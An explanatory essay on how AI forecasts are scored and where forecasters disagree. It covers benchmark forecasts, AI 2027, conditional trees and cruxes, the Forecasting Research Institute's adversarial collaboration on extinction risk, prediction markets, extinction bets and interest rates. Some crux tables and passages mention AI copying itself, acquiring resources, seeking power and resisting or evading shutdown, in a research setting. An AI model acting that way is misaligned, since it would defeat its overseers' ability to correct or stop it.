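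Forecasts of OpenAI's risk grades show how little can be concluded from a few questions. The median probabilities that the grades would rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A simple count of right and wrong answers would have made the forecasts look better, because the medians were above 50% on two of the three questions.

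LEAP's experts, chosen for their prominence rather than an interest in rapid progress, were much more cautious. In summer 2025, their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Todd, who joined the panel that August, reports that AI scored 94% in September 2026. His forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most, and AI had passed that score by the end of 2025.

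The experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, proved wrong even sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted a score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems. A reader of the institute's article noted that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The forecast was too low, but the score only roughly measures how much the models had improved.

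The panel did better on time horizons. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of software task, in skilled human time, that the model completes at a given success rate. For an 80% success rate, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it had reached $100 billion by July.

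Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over these 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. Experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. He attributes his own errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

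The pattern is convincing for benchmarks and revenue, but an October review exaggerates it, because by then a forecast for December can already have proved too low but not too high. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Forecasters also correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on national output or employment by then, and the 2025 participants overestimated public concern.

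In the 2025 survey, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that people with shorter timelines are better forecasters. A person can also expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still think they are weak evidence of when machines will replace workers.

### Scoring a most-likely scenario

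Some of the most influential AI forecasts are stories, such as *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It describes step by step how AI companies might automate their own research and create superhuman systems within a few years. Todd notes that it follows the course of events its authors considered most likely (their modal forecast), and that their modal dates were earlier than their median dates.

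The difference between a forecaster's most likely year and their median matters because forecasts of dates often have a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. If general AI arrives in 2029, it comes two years after the most likely year and one year before the median, so critics could call the forecaster too aggressive while supporters could call the same person too cautious.

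Readers also can't tell from a scenario alone how confident its author is. If general AI fails to arrive by the end of 2027, a reader who treats the story as a 100% forecast would give it a Brier score of 1. The forecaster actually said 20%, which would score 0.04. The best year to name also depends on the scoring rule. It is the most likely year if only an exact match earns points, and the median if each year of error loses a point.

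Detail makes a scenario more vivid, but it also makes some errors almost certain. A scenario with twenty independent steps, each 80% likely, has about a 1% chance of being entirely right, even if no other scenario is more likely. Counting errors is therefore a poor way to judge it. Evaluators can instead compare its pace with that of real events. Todd cites an assessment by the AI Futures Project that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 80% of the scenario's pace, a development it places 20 months after its start would take 25 months.

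Judging by average pace, Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, but an average can hide large errors in both directions. The scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The result also depends on which developments the evaluators include and how they weight them, and these evaluators belong to the project that wrote the scenario. If scenario writers also publish a probability and a date for each main step, others can score those forecasts with a proper scoring rule and treat the scenario as an explanation of the numbers.

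## Conditional questions and structured disagreement

Each step of a scenario such as *AI 2027* depends on the steps before it, so anyone who assigns probabilities to the steps has to give conditional probabilities, meaning how likely B is if A happens. Researchers also use conditional questions to find out why people disagree about a distant risk, by looking for nearer-term events that would change their minds.

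### How organisers score a conditional forecast

If A happens, the organisers score the forecast of B as usual. If A doesn't happen, they void the question, much as a conditional prediction market refunds its traders. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, because a voided question doesn't affect their score. Voiding these questions doesn't create the forecaster's dilemma, because the organisers decide which to void by whether A happened, not by whether B did.

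Conditional questions produce fewer scores, because organisers void a question if its condition isn't met. If each condition has a 5% chance of happening, twenty conditional questions produce one score on average. Telling a correct forecast of 2% from one of 0.1% with the log score takes about 420 scored questions, so it would take about 8,400 conditional ones. Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on a question that will probably be voided.

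Metaculus offers conditional pairs, which ask for the probability of B both if A happens and if it doesn't. One pair asked about a decline at Alphabet, Google's parent company, depending on whether the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024. Because A either happens or doesn't, one of the two forecasts always gets scored. A must be a yes-or-no event, but B can also be a number or a date.

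Organisers can instead ask for joint probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 5% chance, and gives B a 40% chance if A happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The joint probabilities are 2% for both events, 3% for A alone, 9.5% for B alone and 85.5% for neither. Exactly one of these four combinations will happen, so every forecaster gets a score. If both events happen, the log score is

ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B if A).

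Scoring joint probabilities tests the forecast of the condition as well as the conditional forecast. It also requires forecasters to state how likely the condition is and to keep their answers consistent. But if condition A doesn't happen, the score still contains no information about whether outcome B would have happened if A had.

Neither format solves the problem of distant outcomes. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 if it escapes human control by 2030. In 2030 the organisers will learn only whether the condition holds. They can score forecasts of the condition and check whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. But a forecaster who does change their mind as predicted can still be wrong about extinction.

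### The consistency rule and the value of information

A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast of the distant outcome. If C is the crux and U is the ultimate question, such as whether AI will cause extinction, a forecaster's answers must satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C).

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%, gives the crux a 30% chance of resolving yes, and says a yes would raise the risk to 30%. The "yes" case contributes 30% × 30%, or 9 percentage points, of the total risk. The other 11 points must come from the "no" case, which is 70% likely, so the risk in that case is 11/70, or about 15.7%. A forecaster who says that a yes would raise their forecast but a no would leave it unchanged is inconsistent.

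The rule also limits how much people with low forecasts can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't assign more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their forecast to 1%, because a more likely event would by itself contribute more than 0.1% to the risk.

The value of information of a crux is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the ultimate question from its answer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, measure it with the log score. If p is the current forecast and r is the forecast after the crux resolves, the change is worth

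D(r) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)),

and the value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. In the example it is 0.0127. Learning the answer to the ultimate question itself would be worth 0.500, so the crux has 2.5% of the maximum value.

An event can be alarming and still have a low value of information. If the same forecaster thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of an event that would raise the risk from 20% to 90%, the value is only 0.23% of the maximum, because the event almost certainly won't happen and its absence would barely change the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and list them separately.

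### Conditional trees

Popular forecasting questions may reveal little about extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviewing experts could produce better ones. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today's forecast and branches at each crux, with a new forecast of the ultimate outcome at the end of each branch.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They then thought of events at successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would considerably change that probability. The interviewers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

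Staff turned these ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria, adjusting thresholds when the answer would have been too predictable. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five colleagues who knew the views of worried experts answered on those experts' behalf. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question that passed this filter, and eleven experts answered random subsets of those questions. The survey prompted people to revise answers that broke the consistency rule.

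The table gives the average value of some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, housing or work by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that seeks power by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
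| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| No general AI passes tests of both ability and safety by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (from a forecasting platform) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

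This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The comparison used only the superforecasters' ratings, and the experts found one platform question more informative than several from the interviews. One superforecaster also had a large effect on the averages. This person gave AI cutting people off a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question had 25% of the maximum value for that person, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven superforecasters.

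The filter was unreliable too. The question that superforecasters eventually rated highest had failed it and was included only in a later survey. A question about AI making purchases on its own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. Some of the 62 or so questions that never reached the longer survey may therefore be better than those that did.

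Questions can also overlap, so their values can't just be added together. To see how four of them combined, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers. Each forecaster gave the probability of every combination, with the probabilities summing to 100%, and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred. On average, they put the overall risk at 0.94%. They estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four bad events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

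The average in the earlier survey had been 0.25%. Most of the increase came from two people, one of whom had moved from 1% to 4.2%. Working through the combinations may have changed their minds, but so may news about AI, since the surveys were at least seven months apart. Anyone can now forecast four of the questions, along with matching conditional pairs about extinction, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that stays open until 2100.

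### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in April and May 2023, after critics of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament said its participants had not engaged properly with each other's arguments.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, mostly AI safety researchers whom staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had recommended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with a member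 of the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
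|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, even the least worried member of the concerned group gave a higher forecast than the most worried sceptic. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. The groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive. The concerned group's median forecast for an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, compared with 1% for the sceptics.

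Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned participants' argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own leading argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Both camps were multiplying probabilities along a chain of events, but they disagreed about whether survival or extinction required that chain.

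### The best cruxes

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and selected four for forecasts that took about an hour. The table shows some of the strongest cruxes that resolve by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not satisfy the consistency rule.

| Crux | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
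|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
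| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

For each group, the question with the highest value of information was whether people the group already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such people would change their minds only in response to surprising new evidence. If so, these questions are proxies for evidence that nobody has identified yet. Knowing the answers would help predict what someone will believe in 2030 but wouldn't explain what the disagreement is about.

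The median participant in each group would learn nothing from several popular topics: whether US economic growth averages 4% up to 2030, whether AI risk becomes a partisan issue, and whether the government requires tests before companies release AI systems. Many participants pointed out that the US economy had grown at about 4% in earlier booms without AI.

Progress in mathematics also made little difference to the forecasts of catastrophe. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that both estimates were far too low. But the groups had said that such progress would leave their forecasts of catastrophe at 20% for the concerned group and about 0.12% for the sceptics.

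### Closing 5% of the gap

To find cruxes that would bring the camps together, Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated the value of discrimination, which measures how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once a crux resolves. They did this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 pairs, the best crux was the question about AI copying itself and evading shutdown, which referred to METR by its earlier name, ARC Evals.

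For this crux, the median pair of forecasters have the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael's forecast rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely changes, so the gap widens to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael's forecast falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19 points. Blake gives the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22% using the geometric mean of odds.

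Rosenberg and colleagues report that the expected gap is 21.48 points, which is 5.35% smaller than before. That percentage comes from their log-score measure, while weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. Either way, one of the best cruxes that 22 people found in two months would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Most of that reduction would come from Yael becoming less worried if nothing happened.

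Even this small reduction depends on whose probability for the crux is right. The consistency rule requires Yael's forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by her own 31.5% probability for the crux, to average to her present forecast. Since Blake hardly moves, she should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points. In general, if two people agree on how likely a crux is and the same person will have the higher forecast whatever the answer, the expected gap between them can't change. A crux can be expected to close a large gap only if people disagree about how likely the crux is.

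Rosenberg and colleagues give an ideal example. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both say it would be 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. Alice gives this growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Almost their whole disagreement is about whether the growth will happen in the next few years, so resolving that crux would settle it.

If evaluators find no dangerous AI abilities by 2030, as the sceptics expect, the concerned group's median forecast falls only to 22.8%. If evaluators do find such abilities, the sceptics' median rises only to 1%. The groups' disagreement about the near future therefore accounts for little of the gap between their forecasts.

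### Where the disagreement comes from

The cruxes had a small effect, perhaps because the participants missed better ones or considered them one at a time. Several surprises together might have a larger effect, but if ten unrelated cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, about 60% of the original gap would be left. Real cruxes overlap, so ten of them would probably close less of it. For example, an AI that can evade shutdown is more likely to be able to write and release other AI systems.

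People may also imagine different events when they read the same condition. If the condition is that an AI resists shutdown, a worried person may picture it fighting off governments, while a sceptic pictures a minor incident that barely meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts then reflect what they already believed about AI.

The longer-term forecasts suggest that much of the disagreement is about how quickly powerful AI would lead to disaster, which no question that resolves by 2030 can test directly. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's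 median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups disagreed because they reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI behave dangerously before being persuaded.

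Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, so the concerned group may have no general preference for theoretical arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests it is wrong too. That reply would be more convincing if those records covered similar questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

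If the camps disagree about starting points, more debate over the same evidence may achieve little. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people instead borrow the structure of someone else's reasoning and put in their own probabilities. If a sceptic arrives at 15%, they have to find the mistake in either that figure or their original scepticism. If they arrive at 0.1%, the two people can see which step accounts for the difference.

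### The pilot on faster AI research

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey about a shorter chain of events. If AI systems become as good as top researchers at developing AI, progress might speed up sharply, which might transform or endanger society. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting gave probabilities for each link.

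The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model does as well as an older method would with four times the computing power, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

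The experts' median probability of this was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. On the condition that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI systems outperforming people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected that by 2027.

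METR concludes that observing whether AI can compete on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but this is true only if AI succeeds. If superforecasters would go from 8% to 18% after a success, the consistency rule requires them to go below 8% after a failure, while the experts would stay at about 20%. If success has a 20% chance, for example, the superforecasters would fall to 5.5% after a failure, and the gap between the groups would widen from 12 points to about 14. These figures are approximate because medians need not follow the rule exactly.

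The groups disagreed much more about what would happen to society. Both forecast four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained.

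Participants' explanations again suggest that they imagined different things. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that general AI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this, and doubted that even general AI would quickly overcome physical obstacles and human intervention. The medians are unreliable because there were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. But the adversarial collaboration, which had different participants, also found that the camps disagreed much less about what AI will be able to do than about what will follow.

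### Why a conditional probability is not a causal effect

Conditional forecasts can mislead people choosing policies, because the probability of an outcome if a law passes reflects both the law's effects and what people would learn about the world from its passage. Forecasters might put the risk at 10% if a law passes and 20% if it doesn't, even if the law itself would not halve the risk. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A bad economy could help them win and then continue, so the answer might be yes even if their victory does no harm.

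A numerical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose AI turns out to be either dangerous or manageable, and governments are more likely to regulate it if it looks dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that regulation passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without regulation | 50% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with regulation | 25% | 0.5% |

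In one example, a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and regulation halves the risk whether it is dangerous or not. Yet the correct conditional forecasts of the risk are 12.8% if regulation passes and 3.9% if it doesn't, because regulation is more likely to pass when the technology is dangerous. To find the effect of the policy, forecasters have to keep the chance that the technology is dangerous at 20% in both forecasts. The risk is then 5.4% with regulation and 10.8% without it.

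The adversarial collaboration asked people for their probability of catastrophe if a crux resolved yes. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most people considered everything the event would reveal, so they warn against treating the answers as causal effects. The concerned group's median estimate was 18% if certain AI regulations passed and 27.8% if they didn't. It was 9% if there was an enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months and 21.8% if there wasn't. These policies may well reduce risk, but governments that can agree on and enforce a pause are probably also better at handling AI in other ways.

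Answers to conditional questions can be unstable, as forecasts about warning shots show. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk was 37% if AI caused two deadly incidents of increasing size, and 23% if it didn't. In longer forecasts, the median was 17% if the incidents happened. An incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten governments into acting, and people may weigh these effects differently each time they think about it.

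The same issue came up in a forum discussion of the conditional trees study. A reader asked why experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if AI cut many people off from money or voting, even though this might prompt leaders to take the risk seriously. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may not have expected such an incident to provoke a useful response.

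Nobody can score a direct forecast of a policy's effect with everything else held equal, because the policy either passes or doesn't. Alexander describes another approach, in which forecasters estimate joint probabilities for the policy, the outcome and other variables, such as the earlier state of the economy, and then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but manageable for AI forecasters. At least one company does something similar, though no study has tested how well it works.

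For the method to work, the variables must include whatever affects both the policy and the outcome, such as how dangerous the technology looks, but exclude consequences of the policy. If regulation works by making companies more careful, comparing only cases in which companies are equally careful would hide the regulation's effect.

### Testing causal forecasts in replayable worlds

Researchers can rerun a simulated world with one thing changed, which lets them score forecasts of what would have happened. In 2017 IARPA, which had started the ACE programme, proposed doing this with games of *Civilization*, in which players build up rival societies. The Forecasting Research Institute now uses Freeciv, a free game of the same kind.

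*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) distinguishes three quantities. P(Y) is the ordinary probability of an event, P(Y | X) is its probability in games where X happens to occur, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability when the researchers make X happen. The last two can differ. If rich civilisations tend to become republics, for instance, republics may do well later even if the form of government has no effect. To measure the effect of a change, the researchers copy a saved game, make one civilisation a republic or give it 500 gold, and let the game continue. Forecasters see a report on the game at turn 60 and predict what will happen after the change.

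This removes the problem of voided questions, because researchers can create the condition as often as they like. In the June version, they scored forecasts against one continuation of each game. Lee, Merrill and colleagues' (2026) *ForecastBench-Sim*, a larger study in November, replayed each saved situation 1,000 times. If an event happens in 300 replays, its probability is about 30%, and researchers can compare a forecast with that number instead of a single yes or no.

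The November study tested AI models as forecasters. Its ordinary conditional questions were about games of Freeciv. After receiving one true fact about a game's future, the models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The causal questions were about a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people, in which a vaccination campaign reached 25%, 50% or 90% of them.

Alexander expects such tests to show at least roughly how much accuracy forecasters lose when they move from ordinary to conditional and causal questions. The loss may be different for AI policy, because Freeciv has fixed rules and computer players that follow simple programs, whereas the effect of an AI law depends on how companies and rival governments adapt to it.

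## Markets, bets and crowd platforms

In a prediction market, a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share does the reverse. People usually read a yes price of 30 cents as a 30% probability, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by trading until it is right. This incentive weakens when the payment is decades away, and it disappears if the event would leave nobody alive to collect.

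### Prices of distant payoffs

Suppose a yes share costs 5 cents and resolves in 20 years, and a trader believes the event has a 10% chance. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 20 years is worth 1/1.04^20, or 46 cents, today, so the share is worth 10% of that, or 4.6 cents. The trader thinks the event is twice as likely as the price implies but would still expect to earn less by buying the share than by collecting interest.

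Betting against the event is no better. A no share costs 95 cents and is worth 90% of 46 cents, or 41 cents. This trader should buy a yes share only below 4.6 cents, and a no share only when the yes price is above 59 cents. Between those prices, the trader does better leaving the money in the bank, so the price can stay wrong even if everyone agrees on the probability.

For unlikely events, the problem appears much sooner. If an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, buying "no" shares is profitable only when the "yes" price is above 4.8 cents. A "yes" price of 3 or 4 cents may therefore reflect the cost of tying up money rather than a belief that the event is that likely.

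An exchange can fix this by investing the stakes. The buyers of one yes share and one no share together put in $1, which grows to $2.19 over 20 years at 4%. If the winner receives all of it, the trader in the example gains by trading at any price other than 10 cents. The exchange still has to survive for 20 years. Traders can also sell before the question resolves, but they profit only if other people have moved toward their view by then. Self-resolving markets avoid the wait by paying according to the market's own final forecast.

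Delay is an even bigger problem in conditional markets, which refund everyone's money if the condition isn't met. Suppose a share costs 20 cents, a trader thinks it should cost 30, and the condition has a 5% chance of being met within a year. The trader expects to get back 5% of 30 cents plus 95% of 20 cents, or 20.5 cents. After a year's wait at 4% interest, that is worth 19.7 cents today, so correcting a large error loses money. Prices are therefore least reliable for improbable conditions, which include many of the AI events people most want to ask about.

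### Extinction shares and advance payment

In a market on human extinction, a "yes" share is worthless to its holder because it pays out only if nobody is left to collect. Forecast scores that only survivors receive have the same flaw. Anyone willing to wait can sell "yes" shares at any positive price and never have to pay out. If the exchange pays interest on stakes, the price should therefore fall to almost zero, whatever traders believe about the risk. Without interest, the price may stay at a few cents, because few people want to lock up 97 cents for decades to earn three.

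The forum post *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist first, so the pessimist has the money before the world might end, and the pessimist pays back more if it doesn't end.

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan announced the best-known bet of this kind, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* make the result easy to judge, since Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. They also cover what happens if either man dies or the official inflation index becomes unreliable.

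The bet is essentially a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. Extinction would make a government bond worthless too, so he earns more from the bet if humanity survives and other safe investments pay less than 5.5% above inflation. Even someone who gave extinction a 30% chance could sensibly take his side with money they were going to save anyway.

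Yudkowsky's side of the bet is a little more informative. If he values a dollar equally in 2017 and in 2030, he expects to gain only if he puts the risk above 50%. But an impatient person, or one who can't borrow cheaply elsewhere, might accept with a much lower estimate. Yudkowsky also had another motive, which he asked Caplan to state publicly. He hoped to save the world by exploiting Caplan's excellent betting record.

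In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announces a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. Doubling the money in under four years amounts to a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he takes this as a sign that they don't fully believe what they say. Pessimists may also avoid borrowing because banks are reluctant to lend, or because they have doubts and would have to repay the debt if they were wrong.

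Larger bets require more trust, because the optimist needs to know that the pessimist will be able to repay, possibly after years of not saving for the future. Setting aside the repayment as security would solve this, but the pessimist would then have to lock away $200 to spend $100, which removes most of the benefit of being paid first.

A bet on AI that makes the world rich may pay out when money is worth much less to the winner. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky can win $5,000 if world output roughly quadruples. If his own income also quadruples, an extra dollar might be worth only a quarter as much to him. Someone who gave this outcome a 50% chance would then pay at most 20 cents for a share that pays $1, even ignoring the wait. The bet also depends on trust, since Caplan judges whether Karnofsky has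 plausibly won.

### What interest rates reveal

If extinction bets are loans, the ordinary loan market should already contain some information about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the prospect of either very good or very bad AI outcomes should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

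A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this as

r = ρ + m + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly risk of death, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of death, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8%. Growth of 30% a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for AI that transforms the economy without killing everyone, would raise it to 31%.

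To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly, using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. The results were similar for 89 countries when they calculated real rates from ordinary bonds and surveys of expected inflation. Because such correlations don't establish a cause, they also examined how rates moved when long-term growth forecasts changed and when valuable new patents gave people reason to expect faster growth, and these tests supported the link too.

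In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They prefer interest rates to share prices as a guide because shares could move either way. Faster growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those profits, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices further.

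The argument is much stronger against confident predictions than against moderate ones. Suppose there is a probability p that, within T years, AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that an extra dollar is almost worthless to them. A bond that pays out after T years then loses at most a fraction p of its value, which raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − p)/T. The table applies this to a 30-year bond.

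| Probability of either outcome within 30 years | Largest rise in the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not 90% sure of a transformation within 30 years. They don't rule out that investors see a 10% chance, because that would change rates by only a third of a percentage point, which government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide. Extinction forecasts like those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would have almost no visible effect on rates. The difference between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% by 2100 would change the rate on a bond maturing that year by about 0.03 percentage points.

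Other objections concern how people would behave. The blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". This matters because the formula assumes that richer people get less from each extra dollar. If AI made it possible to buy something entirely new, such as decades of extra healthy life, people might save more to afford it. People who fear a disaster might also keep saving in case they survive. The historical evidence can't settle these questions, because none of the four countries has grown at anything close to 30% a year.

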